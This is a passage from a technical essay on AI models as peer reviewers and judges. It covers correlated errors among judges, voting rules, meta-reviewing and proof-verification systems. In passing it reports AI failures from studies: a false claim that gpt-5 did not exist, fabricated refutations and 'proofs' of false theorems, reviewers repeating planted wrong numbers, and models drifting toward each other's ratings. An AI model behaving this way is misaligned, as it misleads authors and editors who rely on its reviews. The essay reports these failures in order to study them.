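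Opus 5.5 was stricter than Opus 4.6 partly because it found more to criticise. After a rewrite that removed evaluative wording, its reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against 30 of the papers and judged similar shares correct, 83% for Opus 5.5 and 87% for Opus 4.6. The two versions also ranked papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73. In Guo's data, Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer on the same papers, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

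A score therefore contains at least two kinds of error. One is random variation between runs, which shrinks when a panel averages many scores. Another is the model's own strictness, which remains however many times the same model repeats the review. Averaging over several models still keeps any bias they share.

### What independence would buy

Let *m* be the share of wrong claims that a judge misses. Two judges who each miss 40% will both miss *m*² = 16% if their misses are independent. *Error correlation*, written ρ, measures how far the two go wrong on the same items beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that always fail together. The share of wrong claims that both miss is

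*m*² + ρ·*m*(1 − *m*).

The second term is the covariance of the two judges' misses, since *m*(1 − *m*) is the variance for one judge. At ρ = 0.7, both judges miss about 33% of wrong claims. The first judge misses 40 of 100 wrong claims. An independent second judge would catch 24 of those 40, while the correlated one catches only 7.

A similar formula shows what happens to larger panels. When *K* equally correlated judges vote, the average of their votes varies as much as the average of

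*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Five votes at ρ = 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Adding judges hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 1.4. At ρ = 0.3, the limit would be 3.3.

Human panels show the benefit of less correlated errors. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) calculated that about a third of the variation in individual ICLR 2025 scores reflected differences between papers, and the rest came from the reviewers. Averaging the scores of about four reviewers raised the share to two thirds. The calculation treats reviewers' errors as independent, so it may overstate the gain from averaging if reviewers share tastes.

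Even when judges are independent, the voting rule has to suit them. If five independent judges each catch 25% of errors, a majority vote catches only about 10%, fewer than one judge alone. This is one reason the majority did so poorly in the feedback experiment.

The table compares rules for five judges who each catch 60% of wrong claims and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, the same rates as the auditor in the earlier examples. To account for correlation between the judges' errors, it uses the *beta-binomial* model, which gives each claim a level of difficulty shared by all the judges. With a higher ρ, more claims are either very easy or very hard for all of them.

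| Reject a claim if | Errors caught, independent | Sound claims rejected, independent | Errors caught, ρ = 0.7 | Sound claims rejected, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only judge objects | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| At least one of five objects | 99% | 41% | 74% | 16% |
| At least two of five object | 91% | 8% | 67% | 12% |
| At least three of five object | 68% | 1% | 60% | 10% |

With independent judges, rejecting a claim whenever any one of them objects catches nearly every error but also discards 41% of the sound claims. If 20% of the claims are wrong, more than half of the rejected claims are sound. Requiring two objections catches more errors than a single judge and rejects fewer sound claims. A majority vote catches only slightly more errors than one judge but removes almost all the false alarms.

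Most of these gains disappear at ρ = 0.7. The majority vote of five judges performs almost exactly like one judge but requires five times as many reviews. The single-objection rule still catches 14 more errors per 100, but it also raises 6 more false alarms per 100 sound claims. As with a single auditor, whether that is worthwhile depends on the base rate and on what happens to a rejected claim.

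Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and choosing each output by a vote among the versions. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently to the same specification. They ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, far more often than independence would predict, and on a few cases eight failed together.

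The students did not need to copy from each other to make similar mistakes. When a problem has a few tricky cases, many people working on it separately will get those cases wrong, and the beta-binomial model describes the same effect. Language models have other reasons to make the same mistakes, such as overlapping training data and, for some models, training on the output of others.

### How often judges fail together

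Kim and colleagues compared models' mistakes on two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the three wrong options. On the second, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

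When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they shared a company or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

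Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so even unrelated models would match more than a third of the time. If a question's official answer is mistaken, accurate models that agree on the correct answer would also be counted as sharing a wrong one. The 60% can't be used as ρ in the formulas, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while ρ also depends on how often they are wrong on the same question. A judge that only accepts or rejects can be wrong in only one way on each question, so Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100% for such judges.

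Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated ρ directly. They had juries of AI judges pick the better of two responses and compared the verdicts with human labels. Some juries were a single model voting several times, with randomness added to its output. On a deliberately tricky set of 419 comparisons, the votes of Qwen3 models correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 and those of MiniMax models at 0.66 to 0.71. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, all below the 50% expected from random guessing.

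The beta-binomial model draws each item's chance of a correct vote from a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the accuracy of a single vote and *s* = 1/ρ − 1. Its predictions of these juries' accuracy were typically off by less than one percentage point, compared with eight or nine points for predictions that assumed independent votes. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their votes were independent. All the judges used the same prompt, which may have led them to make the same mistakes.

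Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate. When they paired a weak judge with a strong one, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But one of the best pairs reached 89.7%, slightly below the 90.0% its stronger member had scored alone. The program also counted any first-round answer it couldn't read as a vote for response A and didn't record how often this happened, so some of the improvement may come from later rounds having fewer unreadable answers.

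Two other studies found lower correlations in mixed panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. No way of weighting the judges could raise that to three. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges, each a model paired with a prompt, to check product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any single judge in it.

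The table applies the formula for independent votes to these correlations, with a panel of five in each case.

| Source of the correlation | ρ | Value of five votes |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model voting repeatedly, Yang and colleagues | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model voting repeatedly, Yang and colleagues | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Judges from one family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Judges from different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 2.1 |

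The rows are only a rough guide, because none of these tasks is peer review and correlation depends on the items as well as the judges. Still, they suggest that five judges from different families, which count as 2.1 votes, provide most of the information that the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* do.

Judges with different designs can also share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give probabilities but write no text. The test used 5,003 judgements that people had also made, such as how well an essay met a grammar criterion. On Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers, drawn from seven of the nine sets of judgements, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. Independent errors would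 have produced about 50%. For Decider, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. Pooling the judges' verdicts never produced a statistically clear improvement over the most accurate single judge.

Some of these errors may be defensible opinions. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, the judges failed together because they all lacked the same information, and clearer instructions would help more than another judge.

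Baumann and colleagues looked for the same problem in peer review. Detection software had classified 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. These reviews resembled each other slightly more across papers than the other reviews did, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467. The gap was wider in a controlled test with 60 papers, where AI reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

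Similar reviews aren't necessarily wrong, since two careful readers who notice the same flaw will also write similar things. The scores are more worrying, because AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores, so they appear to share a standard that people don't. But human reviewers hardly agree among themselves either, and Guo's results suggest that newer models match human rankings at least as well as another person does.

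Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews, while King and Worthington found that AI reviews beat those of paid experts. The two studies measured different things: King and Worthington compared single reviews, whereas the excessive agreement among AI reviews affects how much a second or third one adds. A conference could gain a lot from one AI review per paper but very little from four more.

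### When mixing model families helps

Mixing model families helps most when the judges are about equally good and their mistakes have different causes. We can roughly estimate the benefit by applying the correlations from *SynthAVE* to the earlier example. Of the 40 errors the first judge misses, a second judge from the same family would catch about 11, one from another family about 16, and a fully independent one 24. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also cite 2024 research by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of small, varied models agreed with people better than a single judge did, cost much less, and was less biased towards a model's own output.

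A second model is most likely to correct mistakes that come from the first model's training. For example, Claude Code claimed that gpt-5 did not exist. A model with more recent training data might have recognised the name, and a rule requiring two judges to agree would then have blocked the accusation. But a judge from another company could easily have confirmed the false claim if its training data was equally old.

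A mixed panel helps little with errors that are hard for every model to catch, or that nobody can detect from the material provided. If a paper reports plausible but invented measurements and the judges see only the manuscript, five judges from different model families have no more evidence than one. They may all accept the numbers, and a reader may mistake their agreement for confirmation. Judges that share instructions can also all miss an error if the instructions leave out something they need to know.

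Majority voting can also fail when judges differ in strictness. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers scored the same papers from ICLR 2026, which accepted 27.4% of its submissions. The strictest rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, and the most lenient 99%. They also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between their scores ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. If two lenient models and a strict one vote by majority, the strict model's objections count only when a lenient one also objects. A panel can avoid this by comparing how each judge ranks the papers, or by setting a separate threshold for each judge based on human decisions. Guo's results show that such thresholds can become outdated with the next version of the model.

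A majority of weak judges can also outvote a good one. Rao and Callison-Burch's work on juries and Yang and colleagues' work on debates both suggest comparing any panel with its best member, not its average one. If the panel doesn't outperform its best judge, the money is better spent on that judge alone.

According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), letting the judges talk to each other makes their votes even less independent. Models that read each other's reviews gave more similar ratings, but those ratings did not move closer to human ones. A model from a second family may be more useful if it has to attack a specific claim than if it casts one more vote.

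Anyone who builds a panel can measure the benefit of adding a judge by testing it on claims with known errors, then counting how many of the first judge's misses it catches and how many new false alarms it raises. A mediocre judge whose mistakes differ from the first judge's can be worth more than an excellent one that makes the same mistakes. The known errors have to come from planted mistakes, corrections or human checks, because if the judges' own agreement decides what counts as an error, the errors they all miss won't be counted.

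## Can a meta-reviewer correct the reviewers beneath it?

A panel of any size needs a meta-reviewer to turn its reviews into a decision. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* that the meta-reviewer should do more than summarise. They expect it to know the paper and the authors' reply, discard the unreasonable parts of each review and keep the useful ones. It can change the weight of a complaint, discard it, ask the reviewer or the authors about it, or base the decision on it. For submission 284, a good meta-reviewer would have given most weight to the empty results folder and asked for a source for the claim that gpt-5 did not exist.

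A careful meta-reviewer can tell from the reviews alone that two reviewers contradict each other, that a score doesn't fit the text below it, or that a "critical" complaint concerns a typo. But the reviews often don't show which of two reviewers is right. And if only one reviewer out of five reports an error in a proof, the other four may have checked the proof and found it sound, or they may have skipped it.

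A meta-reviewer who sees only the reviews can't catch an error that no reviewer reported. In the earlier example, an auditor found 12 of 20 wrong claims and raised 8 false alarms. Even a perfect meta-reviewer who saw only those 20 flags could throw out just the 8 false alarms, and the 8 missed errors would remain.

Agreement among the reviewers doesn't solve this problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement looks the same whether two judges are both right or both wrong. Knowing each judge's accuracy helps little, because if two judges each miss 40% of wrong claims, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The paper tested pairs of classifiers that read the internal states of open-weight models and found that the guaranteed minimum of shared error was zero for every pair. Yet with one type of classifier, the errors correlated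 at 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families.

### Eight AI reviewers and an area chair

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tested whether the later stages of peer review correct mistakes made in the first. The team had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. It compared the models with the human records at four stages: the independent reviews, the rebuttal (the authors' reply), the discussion among reviewers and the area chair's decision.

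Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as closely as the reviewers agreed with each other, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. By the formula for independent votes, eight judges are worth 2.4 to 3.0 independent ones when their errors correlate at about 0.24 to 0.33, close to the 0.34 that *SynthAVE* found between model families. The comparison is rough because it treats the human reviewers' errors as independent.

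Many papers get only three or four human reviewers, so eight cheap AI reviews that score as well as nearly three people are still useful. The bigger problem for a meta-reviewer is that the eight models, even pooled, missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. An area chair who reads only the AI reviews can't weigh those objections, however good its judgement.

The missed weaknesses don't show that the AI reviews were worse overall. According to Newsroom America, the models got no credit on the main measure for concerns that only they raised. A second group of human reviewers would also have missed some of the first group's points. Other evidence on the breadth of AI reviews is mixed. King and Worthington cite a comparison of 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a comparison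 of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### Why discussion didn't help

Rebuttal and discussion could both reduce errors. In a rebuttal, authors can point out that a reviewer misread the paper. In a discussion, a reviewer who noticed a serious flaw can persuade those who overlooked it. But as noted earlier, the models' scores converged without moving closer to the human scores, and their shared errors persisted through to the area chair's decision.

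Reviewers sometimes converge for a good reason, such as one of them having a good argument. But if most of the panel shares a mistake, moving towards the majority removes the few scores that were right. It also hides the disagreement from the meta-reviewer. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 7 out of 10 and a fourth gives it 3 because it has a faulty proof. An area chair who sees those scores will probably look at the proof. If the fourth reviewer raises the score to 6 after reading the other reviews, the paper will look solid and undisputed to the area chair.

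The team tried six remedies, among them choosing more diverse models, pointing out the weaknesses the panel had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Pointing out the missed weaknesses was not enough, which suggests that overlooked flaws are only part of the problem. The models may also agree with each other, and disagree with people, about how much a known flaw should count.

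### The same deciders with different reviews

In a separate experiment, nine AI deciders judged submissions using either AI reviews or the original human ones. Newsroom America reports that all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when given AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when given human reviews. All nine recommended one paper that the conference had rejected, but a majority rejected it when given the human reviews.

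Since the deciders stayed the same, the difference must come from the reviews. No voting rule would have helped in these cases, because nobody on the panel dissented.

However, the human reviews had a built-in advantage. The conference's area chairs had read them before making the decisions that the AI deciders were meant to match, so any quirks in the human reviews could have influenced both the chairs' decisions and the AI deciders' decisions.

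The decisions are also an imperfect standard. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two independent committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers. King and Worthington list overlooked major errors and resistance to unorthodox findings among the known failings of human review. In some of the 11.2% of cases, the nine deciders may have been right and the conference wrong. The experiment with the nine deciders shows that AI panels share a standard that differs from the human one, but it can't show whose verdict on a particular paper was correct.

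### Scores hide what the text contains

Review scores may barely drop when a paper contains errors, which is a problem if a meta-reviewer with many papers to handle is tempted to look at the scores first. In one test in *PaperAnchor* (2026), the researchers changed five numbers in each paper's prose so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, then asked AI reviewers for reviews with scores out of 100. The five errors lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points, even though more than nine in ten reviews from every reviewer quoted at least one of the wrong numbers. About one in ten reviews of the unaltered papers contained a matching number by coincidence.

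*PaperAnchor* concludes that the reviewers can see the errors but barely take them into account. That may overstate how well they see the errors, because the count includes numbers quoted in a review's summary, which the reviewer may have repeated from the paper without noticing a problem. In that case the review passes the wrong number on to the meta-reviewer as a fact about the paper. Either way, the average score is a poor guide to whether a paper's numbers are right.

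A meta-reviewer who counts complaints would give minor details too much influence. Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, examined 2,000 papers from four language processing and machine learning conferences. The latest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The AI criticisms often concerned fine technical details that weren't central to the paper's contribution. But ignoring the appendix would be just as risky, since many papers put their proofs there, and a faulty proof can invalidate the main result. To weigh a complaint, the meta-reviewer has to know which of the paper's claims would no longer hold if the complaint were true.

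Discarding minor complaints also protects authors. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) describes an AI system that produced more than 30 points on a paper Li was reviewing. Many journals require authors to answer every point, whether a person or a model wrote it. An author agent that complies with all of them risks spoiling a sound passage with each revision. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect a normal review cycle in a realistic setting.

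### Decisions from a model's own review

If a model reviews a paper and then decides whether to accept it, mistakes in its review can carry over into the decision. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Decisions*, tried to measure this by comparing the model's decisions when it used human reviews with its decisions when it used its own. They split each review into a summary, a critique and suggestions, and gave the model these three parts before it decided.

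The main tests used Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, on three collections of papers. Yuan and colleagues report *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 score for accepted papers and the F1 score for rejected papers. A model can't get a high macro-F1 by giving every paper the same verdict.

| What the model received | PeerRead | ACL Rolling Review | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 0.235 | 0.347 | 0.281 |
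| Its own review only | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.556 |
| Human review only | 0.649 | 0.683 | 0.715 |
| Paper and its own review | 0.238 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| Paper and human review | 0.491 | 0.513 | 0.627 |

The model made better decisions with human reviews than with its own, by 0.142 to 0.159. The gap also appeared in all ten tests of five general-purpose models on two of the collections, and was largest for GPT-4.1. DeepReviewer-7B, a small model trained for peer review, had almost no gap on PeerRead, but only because it also did badly with human reviews.

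The gap reflects more than errors in the model's reviews. As in the experiment with nine deciders, the human reviews were closely connected to the decisions the model had to predict. Yuan and colleagues had no stable official decisions for the ACL Rolling Review papers, so they counted a paper as accepted if its reviewers' average score reached a threshold. This gave the human critiques an advantage in predicting the decisions, because both came from the same reviewers.

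More surprisingly, the model's decisions got much worse when it could compare the review with the paper. The accuracy figures help explain why. With the paper alone, the model was right about 30.7% of the PeerRead papers, with a macro-F1 of 0.235. A rule that accepts every paper would get exactly that macro-F1 if 30.7% of the papers deserved acceptance, and the same calculation fits the other two collections. So the model apparently accepted nearly everything when it saw only the paper, and adding its own review hardly changed that.

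With only its own critique, the model seems to have made the opposite mistake and rejected every paper. Its macro-F1 scores of 0.409, 0.319 and 0.379 match those of a rule that always rejects. This is plausible because a critique lists weaknesses, which every paper has, and the model had little to weigh them against without the summary or the paper.

Yuan and colleagues also added a sentence favouring acceptance or rejection to the model's critique. When the model also had the paper, a sentence favouring rejection reversed 98.7% to 99.7% of its decisions. The model had otherwise ignored most of its own critique. An overconfident reviewer could therefore influence such a meta-reviewer more than one who describes a real flaw in neutral terms.

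Yuan and colleagues also tested whether errors carry over from one stage to the next. If they do, decisions should be less accurate for papers with a poor summary, critique or set of suggestions. They found no consistent pattern, but nearly all the papers fell into the same quality group for critiques and suggestions, so there was little to compare. The models are also old for 2026, and a current one may use the paper and the review together much better. The results are a reason to test a meta-reviewer with and without each input before relying on it.

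### Reviewing the reviews

A meta-reviewer could also check each review for mistakes before using it. Du and colleagues ran an early test of whether models can do this. Forty researchers in language processing read 380 human reviews of 100 papers and marked each sentence that was "deficient", for example because it misread the paper, gave no evidence or offered nothing constructive. Two people checked each paper's reviews separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. About 6.3% of the sentences in the human reviews were deficient, compared with 14% in 60 reviews by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus.

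Six models then received the papers, the reviews and the authors' replies, and tried to find the deficient sentences in the human reviews. Claude Opus did best, with an F1 of 22%, a precision of about 17% and a recall of 42%. An average human review had 30 sentences, of which about two were deficient. At these rates, Claude Opus would find roughly one of the two and wrongly flag about four sound sentences, so deleting everything it flagged would have made most reviews worse.

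Duan and Li's system did much better two years later on reviews written by AI. Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, start from the observation that a poor AI review can be as long, fluent and specific as a good one. An AI reviewer might write that a method doesn't extend to problems with several classes, although the appendix has a whole section on them. Only a comparison with the paper reveals the mistake. They sort the faults of AI reviews into six types:

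- errors about what the paper says
- criticism with no suggestion for improvement
- careless reading that overlooks evidence in the paper
- hostile or dismissive language
- biased or double standards
- claims about the paper without support

An AI agent in TADDLE splits the review into pieces and passes them to four tools. One checks factual statements against the paper and can search the literature, and another classifies any errors it finds. The other two look for missing suggestions and for bias or hostility. A small model that Duan and Li trained on expert judgements then combines the results into a verdict on the whole review.

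On 90 reviews of ten papers, TADDLE's verdict was right 90% of the time, and it caught 74.8% of the deficient reviews. One competing method flagged nothing and was right 68.9% of the time, so 28 of the 90 reviews must have been deficient. TADDLE therefore caught about 21 of them, missed 7 and wrongly flagged about 2 of the 62 sound reviews. Its precision was around 91%, but would fall to about 56% if only 5% of the reviews were deficient.

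The test may have been easier than real use. To get enough examples of each fault, Duan and Li told the reviewing models to review badly in specific ways, such as misreading the trends in figures. Experts labelled what the models wrote, so a review could count as sound even if the model had been told to write a bad one. But a model told to misread a figure may make more obvious mistakes than one that misreads it by accident. The experts also disagreed fairly often about which reviews were deficient.

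TADDLE's tools receive the full main text but only a summary of each part of the appendix and a short description of each figure. A summary would probably show that a section on several classes exists, but it is less likely to settle a complaint about one step in a proof. Jiang's results suggest that AI reviewers make many complaints about that kind of detail.

### Sending a review back to its author

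A meta-reviewer can ask for a better review instead of overruling the reviewer. Thakkar and colleagues tested an automated form of this in a randomised trial at ICLR 2025. Their system checked reviews for vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions already answered in the paper, then sent the human reviewer private suggestions, such as a pointer to the section they had overlooked. Reviewers could change their reviews or ignore the advice.

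The system used five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two independently suggested feedback, a third merged their lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking suggestions, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The reviewer saw the feedback only if it passed four automated tests, which checked that it was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. None of the tests compared the feedback with the paper, so its accuracy depended mainly on the fourth call.

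Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews, and 26.6% of those reviewers then made more than trivial changes, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% figure leaves out selected reviews that received no feedback, mostly because the system judged them good already. Even if none of those were updated, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, which is 13 percentage points higher than in the control group, so the feedback clearly caused many reviewers to revise.

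Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the updated reviews clearer and more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also wrote more in the discussion with authors and were more likely to change their scores after it. But the updated reviews were about 80 words longer on average, and a 2022 experiment at NeurIPS found that people who rate reviews are biased towards longer ones, according to an abstract from the Peer Review Congress. Those raters were also about as inconsistent as people who review papers.

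The trial shows that AI feedback can make reviews look better to other researchers, but it doesn't show whether the feedback makes them more accurate. Li points out that the trial also doesn't cover AI systems that review papers on their own. An AI reviewer might accept bad advice that a person would ignore, and nearly three quarters of the human reviewers who received feedback left their reviews essentially unchanged. The trial didn't test whether feedback helps meta-reviewers either, because ICLR's area chairs never saw it.

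### What a meta-reviewer needs to see

To judge a complaint, a meta-reviewer needs the passage the complaint is about. If the complaint concerns a proof in the appendix, a summary of the appendix isn't enough. For a complaint about the outside world, such as the claim that gpt-5 did not exist, even the full paper may not help, and the meta-reviewer needs a source or a way to search for one.

The meta-reviewer also needs the full paper to find errors that no reviewer reported. But Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that just adding the paper to the prompt can make decisions worse, at least with older models. It may work better for the meta-reviewer to check each serious complaint against the relevant passage and write down whether it holds and which claim it affects before making a decision. This would also make the meta-reviewer less likely to rely on a confident recommendation instead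 of the evidence.

Reviewers should report what they checked as well as what they found. If one reviewer objects to Lemma 3 and another writes "I followed the proof of Lemma 3 and found no error", the meta-reviewer can weigh the two against each other. It can't do this if the second review doesn't mention the lemma. The second reviewer could still be wrong or may not have done the check, but the meta-reviewer can ask for the steps.

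The meta-reviewer should also receive the reviews written before any discussion, since later versions may no longer show who disagreed. The authors' reply should also go to the meta-reviewer, who should treat it with some caution. Du and colleagues decided not to use these replies as proof that a review was deficient, because authors sometimes overstate their results and sometimes give in to mistaken complaints to please a reviewer. An author's concession is therefore weak evidence that the complaint was right.

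*Second Opinions or Echoes?* recommends using AI reviews to raise concerns but advises against letting an AI panel score papers without a person involved at any stage. If people have time to check only some of the papers, they need to include a random sample of the unanimous decisions as well as papers on which the AI reviewers disagree. Checking only the disagreements would miss every case in which all nine deciders contradicted the conference. The random sample would show how often the whole panel is wrong.

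## Does asking for a refutation work better than asking for a verdict?

Checking one complaint against the passage it concerns is easier than judging a whole paper, and the difference can be large. In one example from a test of mathematical proofs, the problem involved a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. An AI-written solution claimed that every cut inside the rectangle must then run all the way across it. A square cut in half horizontally, with its lower half then cut vertically, disproves this, because the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square and no three pieces share a corner. The check takes seconds, but someone first has to suspect that one sentence. Expert annotators had gone through the solution step by step and marked it as correct.

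*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) corrected that label and built a review system, OSVerify, on the difference between finding an error and confirming one. It cites 2024 research by Tyen and colleagues, in which language models often failed to locate a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once they were told where it was. If the same holds for research papers, a checker should do better when asked about a specific alleged error than when asked for a verdict.

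### An accusation for every paper

As the code-review studies showed, instructions alone can lead a model to report errors that don't exist. Models tend to deliver what a prompt asks for. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, cites a 2025 test by Petrov and colleagues in which even the best model "proved" about 29% of theorems that the researchers had deliberately made false. A model told to refute a true theorem may invent a refutation just as readily.

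Even a careful refuter will wrongly object to a sound paper if it checks enough claims. Suppose a paper makes 100 sound claims and the refuter has a 2% chance of wrongly attacking each one. If these errors are independent, the refuter will attack at least one claim in 87% of such papers, and a conference that rejected papers over any single objection would reject all of those.

Nie and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, collecting 16 verdicts from a model on each mathematical solution and rejecting the solution if any verdict was negative. On two of their three test sets, the rule rejected more than 10% of the valid solutions, whichever of two models gave the verdicts. Rejecting a solution only when all 16 verdicts were negative kept at least 95% of the valid solutions but caught only 20% to 51% of the invalid ones.

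### Propose, then validate

OSVerify separates the search for errors from the decision about them. A model splits the solution into two parts at a suitable point, then splits each part again unless it is too small. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, two parts and four smaller parts.

A *proposer* then examines each piece for errors, with the problem and the full solution in view. For each suspected error, it must quote the passage, explain what is wrong and show how the mistake would undermine the result. It must ignore typos and routine algebra, and it may return an empty list.

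A *validator* receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It labels the error "not real" if the proposer misread the solution or the objection is mistaken. A real error is "minor" if it gives no reason to reject the solution and "substantial" if it does. OSVerify rejects a solution only if the validator confirms at least one substantial error.

In the main experiments, the validator judged each proposed error 16 times, and the error's score was the share of judgments that labeled it "substantial". A solution's score was the highest score among its errors, and OSVerify rejected the solution if that score reached a threshold. Taking the highest score instead of the average makes sense for a proof, because one fatal mistake invalidates it no matter how many other steps are correct.

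The proposer is instructed to lean towards flagging a crucial step that has no justification, but the validator is warned that "False FAIL is worse than missed FAIL". If an objection relies on a counterexample, the validator must restate the exact claim and check that the counterexample meets all its assumptions. A missing derivation proves only that there is a gap, not that the conclusion is false. By that standard, Claude Code's line number in the audit of submission 284 would not have been enough.

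The severity of a gap depends on a written standard that the researchers supply. For competition problems, one prompt required a rigorous proof, so a missing argument of any difficulty counted as substantial. For research problems, the prompt allowed an expert's sketch, so the same gap could be minor. Two validators could therefore disagree about a gap without either misjudging the mathematics.

The proposer did not find an error on every pass. On one set of 200 solutions, it made about 1,190 passes over individual pieces and proposed 672 distinct errors, or 3.4 per solution, so more than 500 passes must have added nothing new. But 163 of the solutions were invalid, so these figures don't show how often the proposer proposes errors in valid ones.

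### What the separation gains

Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, judge whole solutions to research-level problems and, as a separate task, judge proposed errors in such solutions. They measured the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

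The rise from 0.68 to 0.90 probably overstates the benefit, because the answer keys differed. People decided which solutions were valid, but another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were substantial. The two models may agree partly because they make the same mistakes. Some proposed errors may also have been so far-fetched that any judge would dismiss them.

The share of invalid solutions that the full system rejects (*d* in the earlier notation) is better evidence, since that comparison uses the same solutions and labels for every method. Nie and colleagues set a limit on *f*, the share of valid solutions rejected, and looked for the highest *d* within it. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120b with *f* at no more than 5%.

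| Test set | 16 verdicts on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On Putnam100, the share of invalid solutions that would reach a human expert falls from 61.6% to 29.6%, a 52% reduction. The average reduction across the three sets is 46%. It rises to 57% after the validator is trained with a reward for each correct verdict on 1,687 proposed errors. For gpt-5-mini, the other model tested, the average reduction without training is about 35% by the same calculation.

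Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. On Putnam100, voting over whole-solution verdicts caught about 40% of the invalid solutions whether it used 16 verdicts or 64. With a budget of roughly 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution, voting caught 41% and untrained OSVerify caught 86%.

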